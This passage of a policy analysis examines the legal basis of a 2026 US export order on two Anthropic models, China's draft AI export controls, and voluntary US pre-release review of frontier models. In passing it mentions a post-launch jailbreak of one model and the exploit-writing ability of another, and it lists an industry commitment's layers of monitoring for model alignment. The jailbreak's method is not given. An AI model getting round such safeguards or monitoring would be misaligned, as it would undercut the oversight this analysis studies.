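The first premise is that a model is "technology", which under the Act must be necessary for some other item, as a drawing is for a turbine. Lutnick didn't identify any such item for Fable 5 or Mythos 5 in his letter. The definition in the regulations includes the word "models", but that wording dates from 1996 or earlier, long before anyone sold a language model.

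Commerce could have relied on the existing rules for hacking tools, which restrict some technology for developing "intrusion software". A model that writes working exploits might count as information for that purpose, but the information must be "necessary", or in the regulations' term "required". People wrote exploits for decades without Mythos 5, so the model helps them greatly but is hardly required. The weights fit better than the running service, because 4E091 had already treated weights as technology. Mayer Brown's lawyers think Commerce had never before claimed control over a model as such.

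Commerce could close this gap by itself. BIS has a holding category, 0Y521, for items it hasn't yet classified, and Mayer Brown suggests BIS could publish a control there with technical thresholds. Every developer would then know which models the government worries about.

### Whether remote use is a release

The second premise is more doubtful, mainly because of BIS's own earlier advice. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS told companies that letting a foreigner use software in the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies have relied on those opinions, which were still on the BIS website after the June letter. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the reason BIS gave for not restricting rented computing capacity: the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology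 to the user". *Why Commerce’s Anthropic export letter may be legally flawed* (Phillips-Robins, 2026) concludes that there was no export to restrict.

Congress seems to have read the law the same way. On 12 January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 to 22. The bill would let BIS regulate remote access to a controlled item alongside exports, re-exports and transfers, as Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains. According to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, the power would apply where use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. BIS had lobbied for the bill, and critics ask why it would want a power it already had. The bill still wasn't law in mid-November.

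That is suggestive but not conclusive. Agencies often ask Congress to confirm powers they think they already hold, and an agency may reverse old advice if it explains why. The June letter gave no explanation. The bill would also fix only one of the two problems with the legal basis, because a court would still have to decide whether a model is a controlled item.

The government's better argument is that the old opinions were about a different sort of service. A foreign company that rents a server brings its own program and gets back its own results, but a frontier model can supply knowledge the customer didn't have. If an American engineer wrote to a foreign agent explaining how to build a controlled device, that would plainly be a release of technology, and it is hard to see why the same explanation should be exempt when a model produces it.

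But this argument covers only answers that contain controlled information. The engineer commits no offence by discussing the weather with the same agent. The June letter, however, applied to every use of the two models, including translating a menu. Under this argument, Anthropic would need a licence for the controlled answers, and the natural way to comply would be a better filter.

### From named countries to the whole world

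Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in listed countries. Canada and France are not on the list, yet their citizens lost access. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but they know of no precedent for using that concern to require a licence for every foreigner.

The government can reply that the provision is meant to address diversion. A Chinese officer would use an account in Toronto or Munich rather than sign up from an address in Beijing, so a control that covers only the listed countries would catch only the careless. That is true, but the same officer could also open or steal an account in Ohio. If the possibility of diversion justifies barring every Canadian, it also justifies barring every American, and a provision on exports can't do that.

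Section 4817 has no list of countries, so it looks like the better basis for a worldwide order. But it applies to technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process, which must include a public comment period. In their letter, the House members asked whether the department had followed the notice requirements. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that the order had gone through no interagency review and hadn't needed one, S&P Global (2026) reported. He may be right about section 744.22, but his answer makes it harder to rely on section 4817, which Commerce needs if it wants to cover Canada.

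A court could have resolved this. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a start-up that builds software for litigators on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion would also seek an injunction. Congress has exempted export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies usually use to accuse an agency of acting arbitrarily. A challenger therefore has to show that the agency went beyond its powers or violated the Constitution. Legion argued that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes allow, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

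A week after Legion filed, Commerce withdrew the controls, which left nothing for an injunction to stop. No ruling on Legion's claims seems to have followed, so Commerce never had to defend its reading of the law and could still send the same letter to another developer.

### The government's case

If the officials were right about the danger, anyone with a subscription might have been able to get around the safeguards on a model that shares its weights with one of the best hacking tools in existence. Officials can write a letter in an afternoon, and it doesn't have to describe the weakness to people who would exploit it. Writing a rule takes much longer. The administration promised a replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025 and issued one in November 2026.

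The government's broader point is that the file is the wrong thing to guard. An intelligence officer who can send Mythos 5 a million requests has little need of its weights. Access even comes with the provider's chips, which a thief would have to find elsewhere. A law that stopped the weights at the border and let the service through would be protecting the less useful of the two. Nor is it strange for export law to cover things without physical form. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* points out that the encryption disputes of the 1990s settled that code can be subject to control, and finds the novelty in applying the rules to a service that anyone can call at any time. (China's draft export controls treat API access the opposite way.)

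This is convincing as an argument about what the law should be. It is also the argument for passing the Remote Access Security Act, which was before Congress but had not passed.

The claim of urgency is harder to assess because the government never published its evidence. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who organised the cybersecurity leaders' letter, told Hendrix (2026), in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, that Mythos is probably the best model for finding bugs and is especially good at writing working exploits. But the public had access only to Fable, which had safeguards. Stamos sells AI security products and Anthropic sells the model, so neither is neutral. Still, the government could easily have tested and rebutted Anthropic's claim that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, but it didn't do so in public.

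Urgency is also a better argument for a brief shutdown than for a restriction based on nationality. If Fable 5 had a dangerous flaw, the sensible response was to take it offline until Anthropic fixed it, which is roughly what happened. Commerce had no power to order a domestic recall, and an export order was the closest available substitute. The order worked as a recall only because Anthropic couldn't distinguish its users by nationality. A developer that verified nationality could have kept selling the flawed model to Americans.

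*Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026) reports that Kessler told Congress the restrictions were a step towards objective, government-wide standards for reviewing frontier models. If so, the government imposed the restrictions before it had set those standards. Ten days before the letter, the President had set up a review of new models that was supposed to be voluntary. HSF Kramer asks how voluntary it can be now that developers have seen what may happen after a launch.

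### Four users

The table applies the rules to four users: a Canadian in Toronto, a Canadian on a work visa in San Francisco, an American in Paris, and a US firm with a subsidiary in Toronto. "Barred" means barred without a licence.

| User | Receiving the weights | API access, older BIS advice | API access, letter of 12 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian in Toronto | Export | No export | Barred |
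| Canadian employee in San Francisco | Deemed export | No export | Barred |
| American in Paris | Export | No export | Depends on the wording |
| US firm with a Toronto subsidiary | Export if the file reaches Toronto | No export | American staff at home allowed, subsidiary barred |

In practice all four lost access, because Anthropic turned the models off for everybody.

The Canadian in Toronto is the simplest case, and it shows how much depends on the second premise. Under the older advice, this person could use Fable 5 all day without an export taking place, but under the letter, their first question to the model counted as an export.

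The employee in San Francisco works in the same office as American colleagues and uses the same model on the same servers. The deemed-export rule makes sense for know-how, because a person can take know-how home. Someone who has used a model for a year can take home its answers but not the model itself. The order was even stranger if the employee worked for Anthropic, because it cut people off from a system they might have helped to build. It is also unclear whether the order covered permanent residents. The regulations exempt them, but Anthropic described the order as covering "any foreign national", which on an ordinary reading includes them.

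Whether the American in Paris could keep access depends on which account of the letter is accurate. According to Anthropic's summary, the order applied to foreign nationals, so an American abroad could keep using the model. Reuters, in a report carried by Dawn, described an order to suspend exports to destinations worldwide and to all foreign nationals. Under that wording, sending an answer to Paris is an export to France, regardless of the reader's nationality. A company facing criminal penalties would be unlikely to rely on the more permissive reading.

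A firm with a foreign subsidiary has the worst compliance problem, because its own software may call the model without any person choosing to. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that internal tools, autonomous agents and any system that forwards prompts could cause an export if foreign employees, contractors or affiliates can use the model through them. For example, a program in Ohio might check code every night, including code from the Toronto office, and post its findings where both offices can read them. Foreign staff would then read the model's answers without ever logging in to it. The firm would have to trace every such route, and an integration that automatically moves to the newest model could create a new one overnight. Legion, an American company with some of its staff in Canada, was in much this position.

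### Whether weights are speech

Even if Congress gave BIS the power it lacks, the First Amendment might limit how BIS could use it. The nearest precedent is a case from the 1990s, in which the government told Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, that he needed an export licence to publish the source code of an encryption program named Snuffle. A panel of the federal appeals court in California ruled for him in 1999. It held that source code was expressive, because programmers write it for people to read as well as for computers to run, and that the licensing scheme unlawfully restrained publication.

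People who quote the *Bernstein* decision often leave out that the panel's opinion was withdrawn when the appeals court granted the government's request for a rehearing, as Lawfare recounts. The full court never decided the case because the government relaxed its encryption rules first. The opinion is therefore not binding precedent, though its reasoning can still persuade a judge.

The argument from *Bernstein* also doesn't carry over easily to weights, which nobody writes for a reader and nobody can read. In Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, legal scholars who disagree about AI regulation agree that the argument is weak. Another Lawfare essay takes the opposite side, arguing that rules aimed at language models deserve strict scrutiny because the models are trained on a body of speech. Under that test, the government must show a compelling interest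 and use the narrowest means.

The fact that people can't read model weights doesn't settle by itself whether weights are protected speech. Nobody can read the grooves of a record either, and the music on it is protected. But a record holds a particular song that somebody chose to put there, while weights hold no particular message until a user asks for something, and the output depends heavily on the request. This makes weights look more like an instrument than a recording, although a developer that deliberately trains its values into a model has put at least some message there.

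The June order raised a slightly different problem, because Anthropic did not want to publish its weights. The order stopped people from asking the model questions and reading its answers. A Canadian in San Francisco has free-speech rights, as do Americans who want to receive information, but a Canadian in Toronto almost certainly has none that a US court would enforce.

Vagle (2026) thinks it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections even before courts settle the question. The Supreme Court set out the usual protections for licensing speech in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship. The censor must decide within a short, fixed time, go to court to uphold a ban, and prove there that the ban is justified.

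The letter of 12 June included none of these protections. It set no deadline, left it to the people it harmed to sue, and gave no facts for a judge to examine. With such protections in place, Commerce could still have acted that Friday evening, but it would have had to show a judge within days what the jailbreak could do that GPT-5.5 could not.

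## China's draft export controls on AI models

In October 2026 China proposed export controls on the technology behind its largest AI models but left foreigners free to use those models over the internet. By contrast, the American order of June had cut off users abroad from models whose weights never left Anthropic's control. Most of China's proposal was a draft for public comment, but a requirement to register exports in advance took effect immediately.

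### The catalogue and the TikTok precedent

China has kept a Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export since 2001. Nobody may export a technology on the prohibited list, and a company needs a licence to export one on the restricted list. Companies may export other technologies without a licence but must file the contracts. According to Xinhua's *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls*, the government revised the catalogue in 2008, 2020 and 2023, and again in July 2025, when it added a technology for making battery cathodes.

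The 2020 revision is the closest precedent for AI models. The first Trump administration had threatened to ban the video app TikTok unless it sold its US assets to an American company. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) recounts that Beijing then added algorithms to the catalogue, including those that choose what each user sees next. An American buyer could still acquire TikTok's users and offices, but it would need Beijing's permission to get the recommendation algorithm. People abroad could go on using the app. The 2026 draft treats AI models in much the same way, leaving ordinary use alone but giving the state a say over transfers of the underlying technology.

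### What Announcement No. 48 would control

On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published Announcement No. 48, which would add 40 technologies to the catalogue: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, counts six of the AI entries as bans and 17 as restrictions.

The bans cover AI that writes and mutates malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. They also cover high-performance agents built for such systems, and models trained on "core data", the most sensitive class of data in Chinese law. The restricted entries are more varied. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists tools for finding software flaws, some chip designs, technology for linking more than 10,000 AI chips into one cluster, and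 translation software for China's minority languages.

For frontier developers, the most important restricted entry concerns the core technology of large models. It covers the weights, key checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, architecture, and methods for making training and inference more efficient. A developer would need a licence to export any of these if the model meets one of three tests:

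- its training took at least $10^{26}$ FLOP;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights;
- it ranks in the world's top ten.

The draft has one entry for models trained on "important data" and another for the core technology of large models, and a model has to meet only one of the tests in the second entry. Akin, Jincheng Tongda & Neal, and ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, all read the draft this way. A very large model trained entirely on public web pages would therefore need a licence, and a small model trained on important data could need one too. News reports disagreed about whether one test is enough. The Straits Times described a restriction on models that are trained on important data and also have 2 trillion parameters or a top-ten ranking.

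China's cyberspace regulator defines important data broadly, as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. The draft exempts a model from the entry on important data if that data is lawfully available to the public. It also exempts a model if such data makes up no more than 0.1% of the training set, provided that the data did not substantially improve core research in its field, the developer took security measures, and the model does not reproduce the data in its answers. Models that qualify for either exemption are still subject to the size, compute and ranking tests.

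The ranking test is the vaguest. In ChinaTalk's translation, it covers overall performance, specialised ability, worldwide usage, safety and training efficiency, as measured by mainstream testing organisations that the draft does not name. A modest model ranked eighth in the world for training efficiency might qualify. Rankings also change, and Akin notes that the ranking at the time of export is the one that counts. A developer could therefore sign a contract for an unrestricted model and need a licence by the delivery date.

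### Why the parameter test matters most

Many Chinese developers use a design called mixture of experts, which divides a model into specialised subnetworks and uses only a few of them for each token (a word or part of a word). This gives a very large model the speed and running cost of a mid-sized one, according to Reuters' *China's MiniMax plans to launch giant 2.7 trillion parameter model*. It also makes training cheaper, because training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out the correction.

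Take a model with 2 trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active for any one token, and train it on 30 trillion tokens. The compute is about

$$6 \times (50 \times 10^{9}) \times (30 \times 10^{12}) = 9 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

The model's training compute is 9% of the compute threshold, but the model still needs a licence because it has 2 trillion parameters. If all 2 trillion were active for every token, training on the same data would take $3.6 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, well over the threshold. With only 50 billion active parameters, the developer would need about 333 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold.

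ChinaTalk, citing Epoch AI, found that no Chinese model released by 20 October had passed $10^{26}$ FLOP and that the largest had used about a fifth of that. The United States used the same figure in its AI Diffusion Rule, and a threshold at that level would not yet cover any Chinese model. Four Chinese models had at least 2 trillion parameters: Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.8.

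A developer could stay under the limit by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters, though a very good model of that size might still rank in the top ten. More models are likely to exceed the limit, because Alibaba announced plans in September for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

### Exporting a technology or providing a service

The commerce ministry explained the draft in a question-and-answer statement, which the technology news site IT之家 reprinted in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). The ministry says the controls apply when restricted technology moves from inside China to somewhere outside it. It does not count a foreign customer's use of a restricted model through an API, an app, a website or a software subscription as an export, because the customer receives answers while the technology stays where it was. The ministry also excludes "lightweight" versions that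 run on a customer's own device, but Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn that nobody has defined how light a version must be.

Installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export, even if the developer owned the servers and gave no one else access to the weights. The ministry would offer an automatic licence for this, which it says would let companies export almost as soon as they file. Automatic licences would also be available for open-source releases, chip manufacturing abroad, joint research that uses foreign resources, and work on international standards. They would cover only restricted technologies, not those on the prohibited list.

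The controls would not cover technology that is already public. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July, so anyone could still copy and run them, although the model's unpublished training code could need a licence. A successor with 3 trillion parameters would need an automatic licence for its first release, after which the controls would not cover its published weights either. ChinaTalk points out that developers have a reason to publish large models before the rule becomes final.

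The hardest cases involve models hosted on another company's servers. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, offers its models through Amazon's cloud, according to The Straits Times. If one of those models became restricted, putting its weights on Amazon's servers would be an export. The ministry's example of an automatic licence concerns a company's own cloud, so Z.ai might need an ordinary licence to reach customers it could serve freely from a data centre in China.

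The table compares the draft's treatment of a restricted model with the American position.

| What the developer does | China's draft | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Serves foreigners from computers at home | No export | No export under older official advice; the June letter required a licence for two models |
| Runs the model on its own servers abroad | Export, automatic licence possible | Sending the weights is an export, but they have had no classification of their own since 19 November |
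| Gives the weights to a foreign customer | Export, normally with an ordinary licence | Same as for its own servers abroad |
| Publishes the weights for the first time | Automatic licence | No control on published weights |
| Shows secret code to a foreigner inside the country | Apparently no export, since nothing leaves China | Deemed export if the code is controlled |

China's position on remote access matches the advice that the US Commerce Department gave companies from 2009 to 2014 but ignored in June 2026. Yuyuantantian, a Chinese state-media account, accused Washington of using export bans to protect its dominance and wrote that China "is not following this path", according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026). The claim is fair for API access, since a hospital in Munich could keep using a restricted Chinese model.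 But the June controls lasted less than three weeks, and China is proposing a standing licence requirement for weights just as the United States has removed its own.

China's approach has the same weakness as the older US advice, because a hacker can get a model's help through an API without having the weights. The ministry's exclusion for services refers to restricted models, so it may not cover a company that sells access to a banned hacking system. It would probably cover access to a general-purpose model that happens to be good at hacking.

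### Registration and the state's hold on its developers

Until the revised catalogue takes effect, a company must register before it exports any of the 40 technologies. According to etnet's *商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026), this applies when a company transfers ownership abroad, licenses Chinese technology for use abroad, or passes ownership or control of it to a foreign entity, and the ministry can add other cases. The company has to name the recipient, the destination, the technology, its purpose and the expected value of the deal. It must judge for itself whether it needs to register, and the requirement also covers exports already under way.

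Unlike a licence, which permits an export, registration only informs the ministry of one. Yuyuantantian announced in late October that two leading developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, had registered and completed the steps for releasing open models and licensing them abroad. The Business Times described this as winning approval, blurring the difference between registration and permission. Exame's *DeepSeek e MiniMax concluem registro para exportar IA* (2026) notes that the announcement named no model versions, destination countries or authorisation documents.

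MiniMax said its registration covers "some recently released and forthcoming models", according to 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026). In July Reuters had reported that the company was working on a model with 2.7 trillion parameters, which would exceed the size limit. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion, so DeepSeek may have registered because of the ranking test, because of a larger model to come, or to be safe. Both companies completed registration within about a week of the announcement, which suggests that the ministry was not trying to hold up releases. The founder of a start-up that sells AI abroad told 财联社 that smaller companies had held back because they had to guess what was allowed.

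In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, an AI agent start-up that had moved from China to Singapore. China's commerce ministry investigated the deal, and a security review led by the country's main economic planning agency then forced the companies to undo it. Beijing had to rely on its powers over investment, but ChinaTalk argues that under the draft a similar sale would need an export licence, and that moving the headquarters abroad would not take a company out of China's reach. National Law Review's *China's Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) lists minority investments among the open questions, so a foreign fund buying a tenth of a Chinese developer might not know whether the deal requires registration.

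Beijing consulted developers before the October draft. On 21 July the Financial Times reported that the commerce ministry was discussing limits on overseas transfers with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, according to Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026). TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) reports that the talks also covered training data and chip designs. The possible curbs extended to open-weight and unreleased models, according to Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies*. The October draft is milder because it gives open releases an automatic licence. Chinese developers also had almost three months' public warning before the draft.

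The comment period closed on 15 November. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, still calls the additions proposals. This is weak evidence of their status, because the article also describes the consultation in the present tense and may have been written before it was posted.

### Beijing's possible motives

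The ministry cites safety as its reason, warning that hostile groups could use AI-written malicious code to attack critical infrastructure, defence companies and government systems. Safety explains the bans on exporting hacking technology and, in the biomedical section, methods for making pathogens more dangerous. It is a much weaker explanation for the controls on large models. A dangerous model does most harm when anyone can download it and nobody can recall it, yet the draft treats open releases most leniently.

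A wish to protect know-how fits the large-model entry better. Chinese solar companies exported technology and production lines and ended up training their own competitors, according to HK01's *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (2026), a Hong Kong commentary. API users receive a model's answers without seeing the methods behind it, so a government worried about imitators can leave APIs uncontrolled. Even an open-weight developer usually keeps its training data and training code private, and the draft would control the code. American companies may need that code less because their models are ahead, but a developer in a third country that is also short of chips would have more use for it. Moonshot, for instance, reports that it raised its computing efficiency by 250% despite limited hardware, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026).

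HK01 also sees the controls as leverage over other countries, saying that China used to fear rivals would cut off its supplies but now has "cards in hand" of its own. ChinaTalk describes the catalogue's recent additions, such as rare-earth processing and magnets, as dependencies that Beijing could use as weapons. AI models so far create less dependence, because a company that has downloaded Kimi K3 can run it for years whatever Beijing decides, while a factory without magnets has to stop. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on the model-sharing site Hugging Face over a year, Xinhua reports. Beijing could still withhold the next generation by refusing the licences it now promises to grant automatically. It could cut off API customers more easily, but the draft does not cover them.

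ChinaTalk attributes the timing to the ministry's wish for better information before it decides what to license. No earlier revision of the catalogue came with an interim register. The form also has a section for exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source releases and to code that companies share with their foreign branches. Officials could not learn much about either from sales records. If the register shows that foreign customers rarely pay for unpublished weights, a strict licensing rule would cost Chinese developers little. If many do pay, the ministry will know which companies would lose business and roughly how much.

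## Government review before release in the United States

China's draft controls would apply when a model leaves the country, while the US government has also sought a say in whether a new model is released at all, even to Americans. An executive order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 invites developers to show the government their most capable models before other outsiders get them. Developers may decline, but ten days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic its export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which showed every developer that the government could restrict a model that worried it.

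### Three reasons to hold a model back

A government might want to control a model's release because the model is unsafe for the public, because it would be useful to an enemy, or because the government wants to use it first.

If anyone can subscribe to a model that finds flaws in software and writes working attacks on them, criminals may use it against hospitals, and a foreign intelligence service may use it against the Pentagon. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks into foreign networks as well as protecting American ones, might want a few weeks to use the model before its targets patch their software. A single test that counts how many working attacks the model can write would inform decisions about criminal misuse, foreign attacks and the NSA's own use.

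When the restriction should end depends on its purpose. Danger to the public falls when the developer's safeguards hold, or when defenders have patched the flaws the model can find. Withholding a model from an enemy stops being useful once the enemy has an equally good one. A government that wants a head start can end the restriction whenever it thinks it has had long enough, and may want another head start on the next model.

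The reasons for review can also conflict, since a patch that protects the public closes a security hole an intelligence agency might want to use. A developer that knows only that its model is under review can't tell whether to fix the safeguards, vet its customers or wait.

### What the order asks of developers

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) makes the NSA's director responsible for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". The director uses a classified benchmark of hacking ability, so a model that excelled at designing pathogens but was poor at hacking would not be covered by the review.

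A developer can ask for this decision while the model is still under development. If the model is covered, the developer may give the federal government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The government and the developer then choose those partners together. The order does not specify which agency would get access, or whether it would get an account on the developer's servers or a copy of the weights. If officials used an account, the developer could see what they did with the model, whereas a copy of the weights would let them keep using it unobserved.

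The government's 30 days come before the release to partners, which may come well before the public release. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* describes the window as 30 days before release, which makes the possible delay sound shorter than it is. If the NSA took two weeks to decide that a model is covered, the government used its full 30 days, and the partners then got another 30, the public would wait 74 days without anyone exceeding the order's limit.

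In return, the government promises the developer confidentiality, cybersecurity, protection against insider threats, and limits on how officials use and disclose what they receive. But the order creates no rights that a company can enforce in court, so a developer whose secrets leaked would have to rely on a separate contract or another law. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems would give attackers another target. Developers may also face probing questions about their models' architecture, their training data and the results of their own adversarial tests.

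The order gives the reviewers no power to block a model. It also includes a clause that its section on frontier models must not be read as authorizing a mandatory licence. That clause applies only to that section, however, and the Commerce Department relied on export law for its June letter.

Some officials had wanted a stricter review. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, an early draft would have made the review mandatory, and the draft that Trump abandoned in May had a 90-day window. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, says he rejected the May draft hours before he was due to sign it, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns.

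The order's stated purpose is mostly defensive. For example, it sets up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and distribute patches. Three days later, Trump signed a security memorandum. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to national-security staff. The NSA therefore has reason to want a new model for its own use as well as to study the danger it poses.

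### GPT-5.6 and the secret framework

Companies were giving the government early access to models before the June order. The Romanian newspaper report *Guvernul SUA intensifică supravegherea inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech* (Jurnalul) says that OpenAI had submitted GPT-5.5 for national-security testing before its public launch. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had carried out about 40 evaluations by then, some of them on unreleased models. Google, Microsoft and xAI had also agreed to testing. The order added the classified threshold and a government role in choosing the first outside users.

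OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a small group known to the government. Anthropic had also released Mythos Preview to a limited group first, in April, but had made that decision itself. When officials know or help choose the first users, they gain some control over who gets access as well as over release.

A staged release of this kind could serve any of the three purposes. Defenders get time to patch, the developer can exclude suspicious customers, and the government can get the model before most of its targets do. Outsiders who see only the staging can't tell which purpose determined its length.

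Officials who help choose the first users also help decide which companies get an early advantage. A bank with the model can fix its systems or get more work done while its competitors wait. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute quoted by Tom's Hardware, warned that this could let the government use the process against companies in conflict with the administration. That fear is reasonable because the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the official who decides whether Anthropic's models are covered works at the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon.

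The administration finished the detailed framework by its 1 August deadline but kept it secret. The White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) describes a process that could influence how companies develop advanced AI even while many of its details stay confidential. The White House had still not published the framework when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

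The government has good reasons to keep the hacking benchmark classified, because attackers could learn from a published test what to look for, and developers could learn how to score just under the threshold. Those reasons don't apply to the deadlines, the choice of partners or the means of contesting a decision. Because all of this is secret, customers waiting for a later model cannot tell whether a delay is due to the government or to commercial reasons.

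By December, the review may have become mandatory in practice. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a comparison in the newsletter Transformer, says that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. It mentions this only in passing and gives no example of a model that the government refused to approve.

### The Joint Commitment

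On September 12, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay asking for the AI industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed. Trump replied two days later that strong regulation would bankrupt their companies, and called the claim that AI would take over the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

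On 29 September, Trump and six executives signed a two-page Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the executives as Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The companies promised four layers of control:

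1. Internal controls watch a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including the risk that it hacks other systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes what they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. ANI's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the document as saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no new legal duties.

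None of the four layers gives the government a say over release. A company could launch a model even if an auditor concluded that the model's controls had failed. The Commitment also covers only safety, not keeping models from rivals or letting the government use them first. This may be why Londoño, who distrusted the role the June order gave officials, viewed the September Commitment more favorably. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londoño (2026) calls it in many ways a positive step, but one that leaves questions unanswered.

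Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to fulfil their promise to hire external safety auditors. The Commitment gives the government no way to punish a company that misses the deadline, but the developers need the administration's goodwill on export licences, chips and contracts.

### How voluntary the review is

A company can refuse the June order's review without breaking any rule, but the Commerce Department can then send it a binding is-informed letter within hours.

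Critics can reasonably call this coercion. People usually consider an offer voluntary only if they can refuse it without being punished. If a developer declines the review, the government can restrict its product on the day it launches, without having to publish its reasons. Few boards would take that risk with a new frontier model, so companies would probably submit to the review even if the order called it voluntary.

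The events of June only partly support this argument. Commerce did not punish Anthropic for refusing the review, since the framework was not due until August and the letter followed a jailbreak found after launch. The outcome is better evidence, because Anthropic promised to work with the government on release protocols while a licence order was blocking its best models.

Defenders of the arrangement can answer that the government needs some means of stopping a dangerous model, and that a power it rarely uses does less damage than a permanent licensing requirement. Under such a requirement, every covered model, even a harmless one, waits for an official's approval. Officials have a reason to be slow, because the public will blame them for approving a disastrous model but will hardly notice if they hold back a good one for three months. BGR makes a milder case, calling the voluntary window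 a "workable starting point".

A light review backed by a firm power could well be better than a licence, but companies would need to know when the government will use that power. The June letter set no technical threshold they could have used to predict this. Congress could keep the light review and replace the export letter with an emergency power with a published test for its use. The arrangement defenders describe would then be closer to one of the bills now in Congress than to current practice.

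### Three bills in Congress

Hashim and colleagues compare the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
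| Stage in early December | Revision of a July bill | New bill | Discussion draft |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Rule before release | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval | Government safety standards |
| What the government can stop | Dangerous models | Any release it has not approved | Unacceptably dangerous releases, and growth in capabilities beyond set bounds |

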